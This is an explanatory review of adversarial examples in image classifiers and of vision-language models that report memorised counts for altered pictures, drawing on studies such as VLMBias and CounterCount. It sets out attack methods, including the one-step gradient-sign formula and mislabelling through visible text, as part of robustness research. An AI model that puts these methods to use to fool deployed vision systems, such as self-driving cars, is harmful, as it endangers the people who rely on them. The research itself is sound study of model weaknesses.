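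Changing individual pixels gives the tester far more options. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so a tester who only nudges each number up or down can choose from 2 to the power of 150,528 versions. With so many versions available, it is less surprising that one of them fools a model.

A model's worst-case performance matters when somebody would gain from causing an error, for example by altering a road sign to mislead a self-driving car. Average performance matters more for sorting holiday photographs, since nobody is choosing the pictures to cause errors.

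### Ostriches, pandas and the gradient

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the classifier label x + r as l, while keeping every pixel value within the normal range. The exact solution is too hard to compute, so they used an optimisation program that balanced the size of r against the classifier's error. With changes that people could hardly see, they made AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs as "ostrich", although it had labelled the originals correctly.

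In an experiment with handwritten digits, crafted changes did far more harm than random noise. A small network still got 51% of the digits right when they had so much random noise that people could hardly read them. It got none right with crafted changes about one-sixteenth as large.

The changes also fooled networks they weren't built for, an effect called transfer. In a test of two similar digit networks, 20.3% of the examples built for one fooled the other, and 6.6% did in the opposite direction. Larger random changes fooled neither network. Some examples also transferred to networks trained on entirely different pictures, so one network memorising its own training set doesn't fully explain them.

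Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method, which needs only one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the change to the picture and J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is and which training is designed to reduce. The loss depends on the network's weights θ, the picture x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the picture. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and ε sets the size of the step. Every number therefore moves by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record, GoogLeNet labelled a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

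Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear score to explain why small changes to a picture can make a model fail. The score multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, changing every number by ε in its worst direction changes the score by ε × m × n. The total effect therefore grows with n, even though each number still changes by only ε.

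In an invented example, a model's score for "gibbon" against "panda" starts at −6.9, which corresponds to odds of 1,000 to 1 for "panda". The picture has 150,528 numbers, and the average size of the weights is 0.01. If a tester changes every number by 0.007 in the direction that favours "gibbon", the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. The new score is 3.6, which corresponds to odds of nearly 40 to 1 for "gibbon". If the tester moved each number up or down at random instead, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically change by about 0.03. For a small grey picture with 784 numbers, even changing every number in the direction that favours "gibbon" would raise the score by only about 0.05.

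That may be why the team needed a far larger step, a quarter of the range from black to white, for handwritten digits of that size. People could still read the altered digits, but one network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training the same kind of network on a mixture of normal and altered digits cut its error rate on altered digits to 17.9%. Training it with random noise of the same maximum size left the rate between 86% and 91%.

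*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the popular linear explanation's assumption that a network behaves linearly in the region around a picture, and concluded that it is false. The original picture and its adversarial version lay in different linear regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The one-step method can still work, because many small effects can add up even if each isn't exactly proportional to the size of the step.

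### Invisible patterns that predict the label

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from these errors that classifiers of this type "are not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They compared these models to a Potemkin village, a false front that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoint. But by the linear argument, even a score that adds up 150,528 small pieces of real evidence about pandas could be overturned in the same way.

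Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, went further and argued that the invisible changes alter patterns that really do help to predict the label. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

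E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over pictures. It is robust if it still agrees with the label after an adversary has made the most harmful change δ from a permitted set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. If many useful features aren't robust, a network that relies on them will be accurate on normal pictures and easy to fool with crafted ones.

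To test this, the team built a training set in which only the invisible patterns matched the labels. For each photograph, they chose a different label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog, and altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that label. They saved the altered image with the new label, so every picture in the set looked wrongly labelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

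| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class given one fixed wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would score 10%. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier that had nothing to do with cats, the new network could not have learned from them to recognise real cats. Its accuracy suggests that unaltered photographs of cats already contain patterns similar to those the alterations added.

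The last row is the strictest test. In that version every dog was labelled "cat", so the visible dog also predicted the label "cat" during training. A network that had learned from the visible animals would have called real dogs cats and scored close to zero. The score of 43.7% means that the network learned much of what it knew from the invisible patterns, even though it could have used the visible animals instead. One objection is that the alterations may have added a little of the visible appearance of the new class. The researcher Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy with random labels. The version with fixed labels answers this objection because its visible content favours the wrong answer.

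The result could explain transfer, since two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn similar patterns. Of the five network designs the team tested, those that learned best from the altered pictures were also the easiest to fool with examples built for the original network.

Not all adversarial examples rely on predictive patterns. Preetum Nakkiran built some that didn't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. The 2019 experiment shows that predictive patterns can cause adversarial errors, but not how many of the errors they cause.

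Researchers also disagree about what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether a network can learn generally useful representations of images from these patterns alone, a harder test than accuracy on a single task, and finds that it cannot. Both views could be partly right, because a fragment of a whisker may help to separate cats from frogs but be of little use for anything else.

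### Signal, noise or artefact

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) accepts that the patterns aren't noise but questions whether that makes them real properties of the objects. He adds a third possibility, the artefact, which arises from the way a picture is made or processed but can still be predictive. For example, a lens flare shows roughly where a light source is and how bright it is, but its shape also depends on the lens. In the Gibbs phenomenon, an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, and the curve overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot correctly marks the jump's position but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

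A neural network might produce something similar as it processes a picture, or it might pick up traces left by the camera. If people happened to photograph cats mostly with one brand of phone, traces of that phone's image processing would predict the label "cat" even though they aren't features of cats.

Buckner connects this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction, the practice of generalising from observed cases. An object is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of which similarities to rely on, because those similarities had helped their ancestors survive. A network lacks that history, and its training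 favours any pattern that has predicted the labels so far.

Buckner says it would be too hasty to dismiss the patterns as artefacts. Some birds see colour contrasts in plumage that are real but invisible to most people. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. A lens flare can spoil a photograph, but a film director may add one deliberately.

Buckner recommends triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and trusting the results they have in common. Transfer between network designs is evidence of this type, but it can't rule out artefacts of photography, because networks trained on the same collection learn from pictures taken with the same cameras and saved in the same file formats. Ilyas and colleagues also took their test pictures from the same collections as their training pictures. Repeating their experiment with test photographs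 from other cameras would show whether the patterns still predict the label. Buckner also suggests intervention, or checking whether manipulating a feature changes the thing it is supposed to describe.

### Whether people can see what the model responds to

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments to test whether people can guess a model's wrong answers. If they can, those answers probably depend on something visible. The first experiment used 48 artificial patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, including a round golden blob that it labelled a "bagel". About 200 people saw each pattern with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns, and guessed which one AlexNet had given that pattern. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

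The task was harder when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the golden blob, but people still tended to prefer the first choice for 71% of the patterns. In another version, people saw all 48 labels and answered the question "What is this?" Their answers matched AlexNet's more often than chance on 81% of the patterns.

Zhou and Firestone think the explanation may be the difference between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Image classifiers can't express that difference, which may also be why some labelled a cat filled with small crosses as chain mail.

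These experiments mostly used visible patterns, including altered digits, patches of noise in the corner of a photograph, and a computer-rendered orange whose added texture made a classifier call it a power drill. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see the gibbon in the altered panda image, but argue that this may reflect the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Some changes of this kind are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

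Even for visible patterns, the agreement may be shallow. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) reanalysed the results and found that agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Someone who sees no bagel in a golden blob can still judge that "bagel" fits it better than most labels drawn at random. In five further experiments that controlled which images and alternative labels people saw, agreement fell to nearly chance. It was especially low when the alternatives also matched something superficial in the picture.

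Other studies test whether people make the same errors as models. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs so that people who saw them for about 63 milliseconds were more likely to choose the wrong animal, such as "cat" for a dog. Their method included a model of the human retina, so it was partly designed to affect people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtle alterations can influence human judgements too. This effect is much weaker than fooling someone, since a person who finds an altered elephant very slightly more clock-like than another picture still sees an elephant. But if people respond at all to changes they don't notice, some of the patterns that fool models may not be entirely foreign to human vision.

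### Photographs chosen because a model failed

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected difficult pictures without altering any. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse with one another, and downloaded photographs of them from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and a search engine. They ran ten crops of each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear pictures by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs.

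For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter. A shortlist with more varied errors had 1,452, and the final set has 80, about one in a thousand of the downloads. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't mean that a classifier fails on most photographs of dragonflies.

The two models used to select the images should score close to zero, because the filter removed the images they got right. Another model's score depends on how many errors it shares with those two. Suppose models A and B are each right on 90% of ordinary photographs, and a tester keeps only the ones that A gets wrong. A scores 0%. B scores 90% if its errors are unrelated to A's, and 0% if it makes exactly the same errors.

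Other classifiers of the time did about as badly as ResNet-50. They usually scored 90% or more on normal photographs of the 200 classes, but on ImageNet-A, VGG-19 scored 2.1% and DenseNet-121 scored 2.2%. This is good evidence that the networks shared weaknesses. People can still recognise most of the pictures. The team estimates that they are right about 90% of the time, though that estimate comes from graduate students who had memorised the class list.

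Many of the errors resemble those in the earlier sections. Classifiers answered "hummingbird" for hummingbird feeders and "shovel" for snow, and labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. The researchers noticed these patterns while reviewing tens of thousands of candidates, but didn't edit the pictures to find which cue caused each error.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
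|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| The same, trained to resist tiny adversarial changes | 1.7% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152, a modified design | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Training against tiny changes gave no protection against difficult natural photographs. How the photographs were selected also makes the models' ranking hard to interpret. DeiT-base differs from ResNet-50 in design and training, so part of its advantage may come from making different errors rather than fewer. A fairer comparison would use several unrelated models to select the photographs, or select them without using any model.

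These scores date from 2021 or earlier, and the comparison did not include CLIP, so DeiT-base's 28.2% does not show how well current models can do on these photographs.

### Small changes and recent models

Researchers still find that small changes affect newer models, though much recent work has moved away from invisible, worst-case changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary editing, such as compression and changes in brightness or contrast. They measured how far each edit moved the vector that a model computes for a picture, and found the models "generally non-robust". The edits also lowered accuracy when other programs used the vectors to classify pictures. Nobody designed these edits to cause errors, so they matter more to ordinary users than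 the altered panda does. The team proposes extra training that makes the vectors more stable without making them less useful.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks could visibly change a picture as long as its meaning stayed clear to people. For CLIP models, more training data helped little unless the data's quality was also controlled. Even the best models made errors that people easily avoided.

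Researchers also still study invisible changes to images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its conclusion in its title, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) examines vision-language models, which an attacker can target through the picture or the text. A visible written label can also mislead some models, and an attacker doesn't need to calculate gradients to make one.

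## Recognising an object but missing what was altered

When image classifiers failed, they mostly named the wrong object, while vision-language models more often name the right object but get its details wrong. These models are good at identifying unusual colours, such as that of a blue strawberry, but much worse at detecting altered parts, such as an extra leg or a missing tail.

Tests with ordinary pictures rarely reveal this failure. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* tested eight models on common-sense questions about ordinary scenes, but replaced the pictures with random noise. The models still answered more than 95% of the questions correctly on average.

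### Dogs with five legs

Vo and colleagues built a test called VLMBias from seven kinds of picture. For the animals, they asked OpenAI's o4-mini for a list of 100 well-known species, had Google's image generator Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side, and then told the generator to add a leg. They inspected the results and kept one clear picture for each of 91 animals, 23 of them birds with three legs and 68 of them mammals with five.

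Image generators also made the altered logos, which appear on cars and sports shoes. The generators had some of the same trouble as the models under test. When the team asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings in its badge, it often drew the usual four.

Code drew the other pictures, so no image generator could affect them. It added or removed one star or stripe on national flags, removed or replaced one piece on chessboards, and added or removed one row or column on game boards. It also drew optical illusions, half in their standard form and half altered so that the well-known answer is false. In the standard Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles appear to differ in size, while in the altered version they actually differ. The last group consists of grids in which one cell breaks an invented pattern, so the "canonical" answer comes from the neighbouring cells rather than from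 knowledge of the world.

The team tested five models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five correctly named every subject and gave every usual count on 66 unaltered pictures, so they knew the standard answers. Their averages on the altered pictures were as follows.

| Pictures | Correct | Canonical answer (bias rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% | 94.14% |
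| Car and shoe logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Average of the seven | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The averages in the last row understate the problem because they include the illusions and the grids. The score for illusions includes the standard ones, on which the models did well, and the bias rate for illusions is close to the share of all wrong answers. The grids don't test knowledge of familiar things. On the five kinds of picture that alter something familiar, the models were right 9.2% of the time and gave the canonical answer 87.5% of the time.

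The wording of the question doesn't explain the errors. Replacing "How many legs does this animal have?", which a model might take as a question about the species, with "Count the legs of this animal" raised average accuracy by only about one point. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" and similar questions about the other subjects, the models were right on every original picture but on only 25.11% of the altered ones. The errors weren't random either. When o4-mini and Claude answered the questions five times, each model's most frequent answer accounted for about 93% of its replies on average. The models rated their own confidence at 91%.

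### When the rest of the dog disappears

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that background cues lead the models to the canonical answer.

"Background" has a broader meaning here than in the tests with composite images. In an experiment the team describes as similar, they removed the background by cropping an animal's picture to the lower half, where the legs are. This removed most of the dog along with the lawn. The dog's head and body, rather than anything behind the dog, may prompt the answer "four".

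The gain also accounts for only about half of the fall in canonical answers. The models often replaced the usual number with another wrong one, and these other errors rose from about 7% to 27% of answers, perhaps because the crops were hard to read or the models are poor at counting.

An experiment with hints supports the second explanation for at least one model. The team showed o4-mini two labelled examples, an ordinary animal and one with an extra leg, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on the animal pictures fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. It mostly stopped answering "four" but still could rarely find the right number. With the same hints, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, so it could count the legs correctly in most of the pictures when told to expect an unusual number.

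### Recall or miscounting

*CounterCount* tries to separate these two faults by keeping the counting easy. It used Google's Nano Banana image generator to draw ordinary pictures and then change the number of one kind of part in each, leaving everything else alone. People checked every pair and had the failures redrawn. The final 554 pairs show 379 subjects, including giraffes with five heads, cars with six wheels and a Starbucks logo with two crowns.

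The team tested 16 models. Fourteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The other two were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was its maker's strongest model. The models ran with reasoning turned off, so they did not work through the problem in text before answering. Each question had four numbers to choose from, always including the true count and the canonical one.

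People were right on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Sonnet 5 had the highest model score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Google's Gemma-4-31B was the best model on the altered pictures, at 64.6%.

On the altered pictures, the models gave the canonical number in 39.1% of their answers and another wrong answer in 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were canonical. If a model that lost count picked one of the three wrong options at random, the figure would be 33%. If it miscounted by one instead, the figure would be about half, since a model that miscounts five legs will probably say either six or the canonical four. The actual figure is well above both. When the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing from a list, about 74% of their errors were still canonical, so seeing the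 canonical number among the options doesn't explain the result either.

Counting ability does play a part. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when there were two of the parts in question to 20% when there were seven or more. This may explain why flags, which the models in VLMBias failed on, were among the easier subjects in *CounterCount*, with 78% correct. A Japanese flag with a second red circle has very little to count, while an altered European Union flag may require telling 11 or 13 stars from the usual 12. The models in *CounterCount* are also newer, which may also have helped.

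The strength of the expectation also matters. Models were right on 82% of the altered buildings but only 20% of the altered insects, spiders and similar creatures, for which they gave the canonical answer 73% of the time. Spiders are consistently described as having eight legs, while the number of chimneys on a cottage varies. Insects and spiders also have more legs to count, so it is hard to separate the effect of expectation from the difficulty of counting.

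### Missing parts and extra parts

Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number 64 to 67% of the time when the edit removed something, such as one of an animal's four legs, and 22 to 36% of the time when it added something, such as two more tails.

Unlike a missing tail, an extra one adds something visible to the image. Inferring parts that aren't visible can also be reasonable. In a photograph of a horse from the side, one leg often hides another, and "four" is still the right answer. Training on such photographs could lead models to report parts they can't see, much as GPT-5 reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. *CounterCount* keeps the edited area in full view to rule out, as far as possible, that a missing part is merely hidden.

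A habit of filling in hidden parts can't explain the VLMBias results, because every altered animal in that test had one extra leg. The bias rate for those animals was 94%, so extra parts seem to be harder for models to notice in VLMBias than in *CounterCount*. This is likely in part because VLMBias adds only a single leg, which is easy to overlook among the others, while *CounterCount* often adds several parts, and a giraffe with five heads is hard to mistake for a normal one.

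### Blurring, warnings and reasoning

If a model answers from memory as soon as it recognises the subject, making the subject harder to recognise or giving the model a reason for doubt should improve its answers. *CounterCount* tested several such changes. The table gives their average effects on altered pictures, in percentage points, when the models chose among four numbers.

| Change | Models | Correct answers | Canonical answers |
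|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Turning reasoning on | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Strengthening attention to the parts to count | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

All the changes helped, but none closed more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap between ordinary and altered pictures. Blurring may have done little because it left the subject recognisable. A sharp leg or feather still suggests a bird, and stronger blurring would have made it unclear which parts belonged to which animal.

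Warning the models that counts might be unrealistic and telling them to count only what they saw raised their accuracy to 53.8%. In VLMBias, telling the models to ignore what they already knew added 1.87 points, and asking them to check their answers added 2.70.

Naming the subject in the question seems to matter little if the subject is visible. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" changed almost nothing, so recognising the parrot in the picture must be enough to bring up the usual number. However, accuracy fell by 4.49 points when Vo and colleagues printed the subject's name above each picture, for instance "Adidas" over a shoe.

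The result for reasoning comes from one run of four open-weight models, so it is only a rough guide to how reasoning affects the strongest systems. VLMBias adds a little more evidence from the reasoning models GPT-5 and Grok 4, which were released later in 2025 than most of the others and scored 30.72% and 17.71%. GPT-5 got 84.72% of the altered chessboards right but only 4.76% of the animals. A chessboard has a known layout that a model can go through square by square, which may be why reasoning helps more with chessboards.

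Among the reasoning models without image tools, accuracy rose with longer reasoning to about 40%, then fell as reasoning grew longer still. The researchers call this decline overthinking. But the models may also reason longest about the pictures that are hardest for them, in which case the long reasoning would not be the cause of the errors.

The studies disagree about whether larger models are more prone to recall. In VLMBias, the larger versions of two open-weight models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, gave more canonical answers than the smaller ones, and the researchers suggest that more knowledge brings more bias. In *CounterCount*, larger models gave fewer canonical answers in every family except Gemma 3. *CounterCount* compares more models and newer ones, so size probably isn't harmful in general.

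### What the model has registered

A model may give the canonical answer because its image encoder didn't encode the fifth leg, or because it did but that information didn't affect the answer. Vo and colleagues looked for the information inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small open-weight model. They generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs, then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted numbers, to tell the two groups apart using only the model's internal vectors.

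| Where the vectors came from | Four legs or five | Four rectangles or five |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 95.26% | 99.42% |
| After conversion for the language model | 91.24% | 98.41% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.08% | 100.00% |
| The model's own answers | 49.71% | 65.52% |

The model's own answers about animals were no better than guessing, which would score 50%, and it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged ones. Yet the classifier could separate four-legged from five-legged animals using the model's vectors, even those from the last layer. The objects that ViT-B/16 detected and then lost in composite images show a similar pattern.

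Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The experiment supports this only in part. The generator draws a four-legged animal first and then adds a leg, so the classifier may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg. The rectangles avoid that problem, but the model did only moderately better than chance on them, even though there is no usual number of rectangles to memorise. Because the model has such trouble telling four shapes from five, it is a poor test of whether memorised knowledge causes its errors in counting legs. Its language model is also very small, with half a billion parameters.

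*CounterCount* measured attention in larger models, meaning the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the altered parts 35.2% more attention per image patch when it chose the right number than when it was wrong. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. This correlation doesn't show that the extra attention caused the right answers, because a clearer picture could increase both attention and accuracy.

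The team therefore changed the attention directly. Each attention head scores the positions in the input and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The team added log α to the scores of the patches showing the parts to count, which multiplies their share by α before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If a head gave the legs 10% of its attention, α = 3 would raise this to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The team applied the change to the 5 to 10% of heads that already tended to attend to the right area, and in some versions also masked the rest of the image for those heads.

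Accuracy rose for all 14 open-weight models, by 3.3 points on average. Since the change adds no new information to the picture, the models must have had some evidence that they weren't using. But the average is optimistic, because the team tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. The method also needs people to mark the altered parts by hand, which shows the model where to look. If too little attention were the main cause, this help should recover far more than 3 of the 42 points, so either too little attention is a minor cause or the method is a crude way of correcting it.

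### Pointing, cropping and zooming

Some models are trained to count by pointing. Moondream-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, lists the coordinates of every leg it finds, and the length of the list is its answer. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, it got 74.36% of the altered animals right, against 2.12% for the five much larger models. Molmo-72B, which can answer with or without pointing, got 90.11% of the animals right when it pointed. These results show that the legs are visible enough for a model to find. Pointing doesn't work on every kind of image, though, as Moondream scored 1.79% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids.

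Prompting the five general models to do the same, locating each leg before counting, raised their average on the animals only slightly, from 2.12% to 2.80%.

Another option is to let the model run code to crop or enlarge a picture before answering. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini on pictures of the same size, and its accuracy was 23.18% without these tools and 25.08% with them. It used the tools on fewer than a third of the questions. It got 51.59% of those right, but it chose when to use the tools, so these may have been questions where they are especially useful. On the animal pictures, it was right only 8.33% of the time even when it used them.

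In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) removed that choice by giving models ready-made close-ups. Their test, PriVE-Bench, pairs ordinary pictures with altered ones of five kinds: objects with a part missing, objects with unusual counts, changed fashion logos, everyday objects with an unusual feature, and brain scans in which the tumour comes from a different type of scan. The team tested each model with a crop of the altered region and with the whole picture plus an enlarged panel. The last column gives the change in accuracy for whichever format worked better for that model.

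| Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures | Canonical answers on altered | Change with a close-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | −5.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | −0.7 |

The close-ups helped both proprietary models, GPT-5 and Claude, but only one of the six open-weight models, and that one only marginally. Poor access to detail therefore explains some of the proprietary models' errors, while the open-weight models mostly failed to use the detail even when a close-up showed it. The eight models did worst at counting, where their average accuracy fell from 83.1% on ordinary pictures to 17.0% on altered ones, and neither kind of close-up improved it.

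These figures come from a deliberately hard test. The prompts mention the usual fact before asking about the picture, and reasoning was turned off wherever possible. Some of the questions are difficult even without an alteration; the average on ordinary brain scans was only 53.4%. An alteration doesn't always make a question harder, though. GPT-5 scored 85.1% on altered everyday objects and 72.6% on ordinary ones.

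Sun and colleagues also showed the models both pictures of a pair together, without indicating which was altered. Seven of the eight models improved overall, GPT-5 by 7.8 points. But every model except GPT-5 did worse on objects with a missing part than it did with the altered picture alone. The researchers suggest that seeing the normal object may strengthen the expectation of a normal object. This would fit the results of *CounterCount*, where models had difficulty with removed parts.

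None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026 with both reasoning and image tools turned on. GPT-5, the best general model reported on VLMBias, dates from 2025, and *CounterCount* tested its two proprietary models without reasoning.

### Burning ice and boats in bathrooms

*Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* introduces ContraSense, a test that goes beyond counting to other scenes that contradict expectations, such as a small boat in a bathroom, a cat that towers over buildings and a burning ice cube. GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions and questions, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev produced the pictures. Five people then checked 18,000 candidates against their descriptions and kept 4,698.

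The eight models are older than those in *CounterCount* and include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and LLaVA-NeXT. GPT-4.1 scored highest on the strange scenes, with 60.03%, compared with its 86.08% on ordinary ones. People scored 96.04% on the strange scenes. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions. Its lowest score, 45.45%, was on objects in an impossible state or with the wrong function, such as the burning ice.

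The scoring makes these percentages look lower than they would in most tests. Each picture comes with six questions, about things such as the objects, their colours and their number, and a picture counts as correct only if a model gets all six right. A model's overall score therefore can't be higher than its score on any one type of question. But most models scored around 30% on colour and every model scored above 35% overall, which is hard to reconcile with that rule.

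ContraSense is also weaker evidence of recall than the counting tests. It records whether an answer was wrong, but not whether a wrong answer was the canonical one. Its ordinary scenes show different things from its strange ones, so the drop may partly reflect harder pictures. Several models also favoured the first few options on the list and neglected the last, so some errors have nothing to do with the scene.

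### People in a hurry

People also miss oddities that they are able to see. Someone leafing through holiday photographs could easily overlook a dog's fifth leg. If the models' errors are of this kind, they may result more from not checking for anything unusual than from a fault in vision.

The comparison isn't quite fair to people, because the models were asked about the legs. Vo and colleagues asked 78 people the same kind of question. Each person saw five ordinary and five altered animals, for a fixed time that differed between groups.

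| Viewing time | Right on altered animals | Canonical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.00% | 34.44% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.00% | 17.50% |
| 1 second | 82.86% | 14.29% |
| 2 seconds | 93.75% | 5.00% |
| Five models, no time limit | 2.12% | 94.14% |

When people saw the picture for only a fifth of a second, about two thirds of their errors were canonical answers, a similar share to the models in *CounterCount*. People evidently fall back on what they know when they have barely seen the picture. With two seconds to look, they rarely did, whereas the models gave the canonical answer almost every time even though they could process the whole picture.

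However, the people in these studies had good reason to look for alterations. Half of the animals in the VLMBias experiment were altered, so most participants would have come to expect them after a few pictures. *CounterCount* admitted only people who had passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered. Its figure of 97.5% is the accuracy of a majority vote among 25 people for each picture, who had up to 25 seconds to look. If each person were right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The score shows that the pictures are readable, but individuals may still make frequent mistakes.

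A fairer test would show each unsuspecting person a single altered picture among many ordinary ones and count how often people answer "four". None of these studies did this. The closest available comparison is the results with a warning, where both people and models had been told that some pictures were altered. People scored 97.8%, while the models still gave the canonical answer for about a third of the altered pictures.

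## Two explanations of the failures: shortcuts and gaps in the training data

Researchers mainly explain these failures in two ways. A network that labels a goat in a tree as a bird may have learned to rely on an easy cue, such as foliage, that usually appears with birds. Or its training pictures may have included too few goats in trees. Researchers would address the first problem by changing the training method and the second by changing the training pictures.

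### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut by the tests it passes and fails. Of all the possible rules for labelling pictures, some fail even on the training pictures. Others get those right but fail on new pictures of the same kind, because they depend on details of individual photographs. A shortcut works on both but fails on pictures that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three.

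Test pictures are "of the same kind" as the training pictures if they come from the same probability distribution P(x, y), where x is a picture and y is its label. If they come from a different distribution Q(x, y), there is a distribution shift. The shift may change how often a label occurs, what the labelled objects look like or which backgrounds they appear on.

One of the paper's examples is a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays. It did well at the hospitals that supplied its training scans but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. This helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

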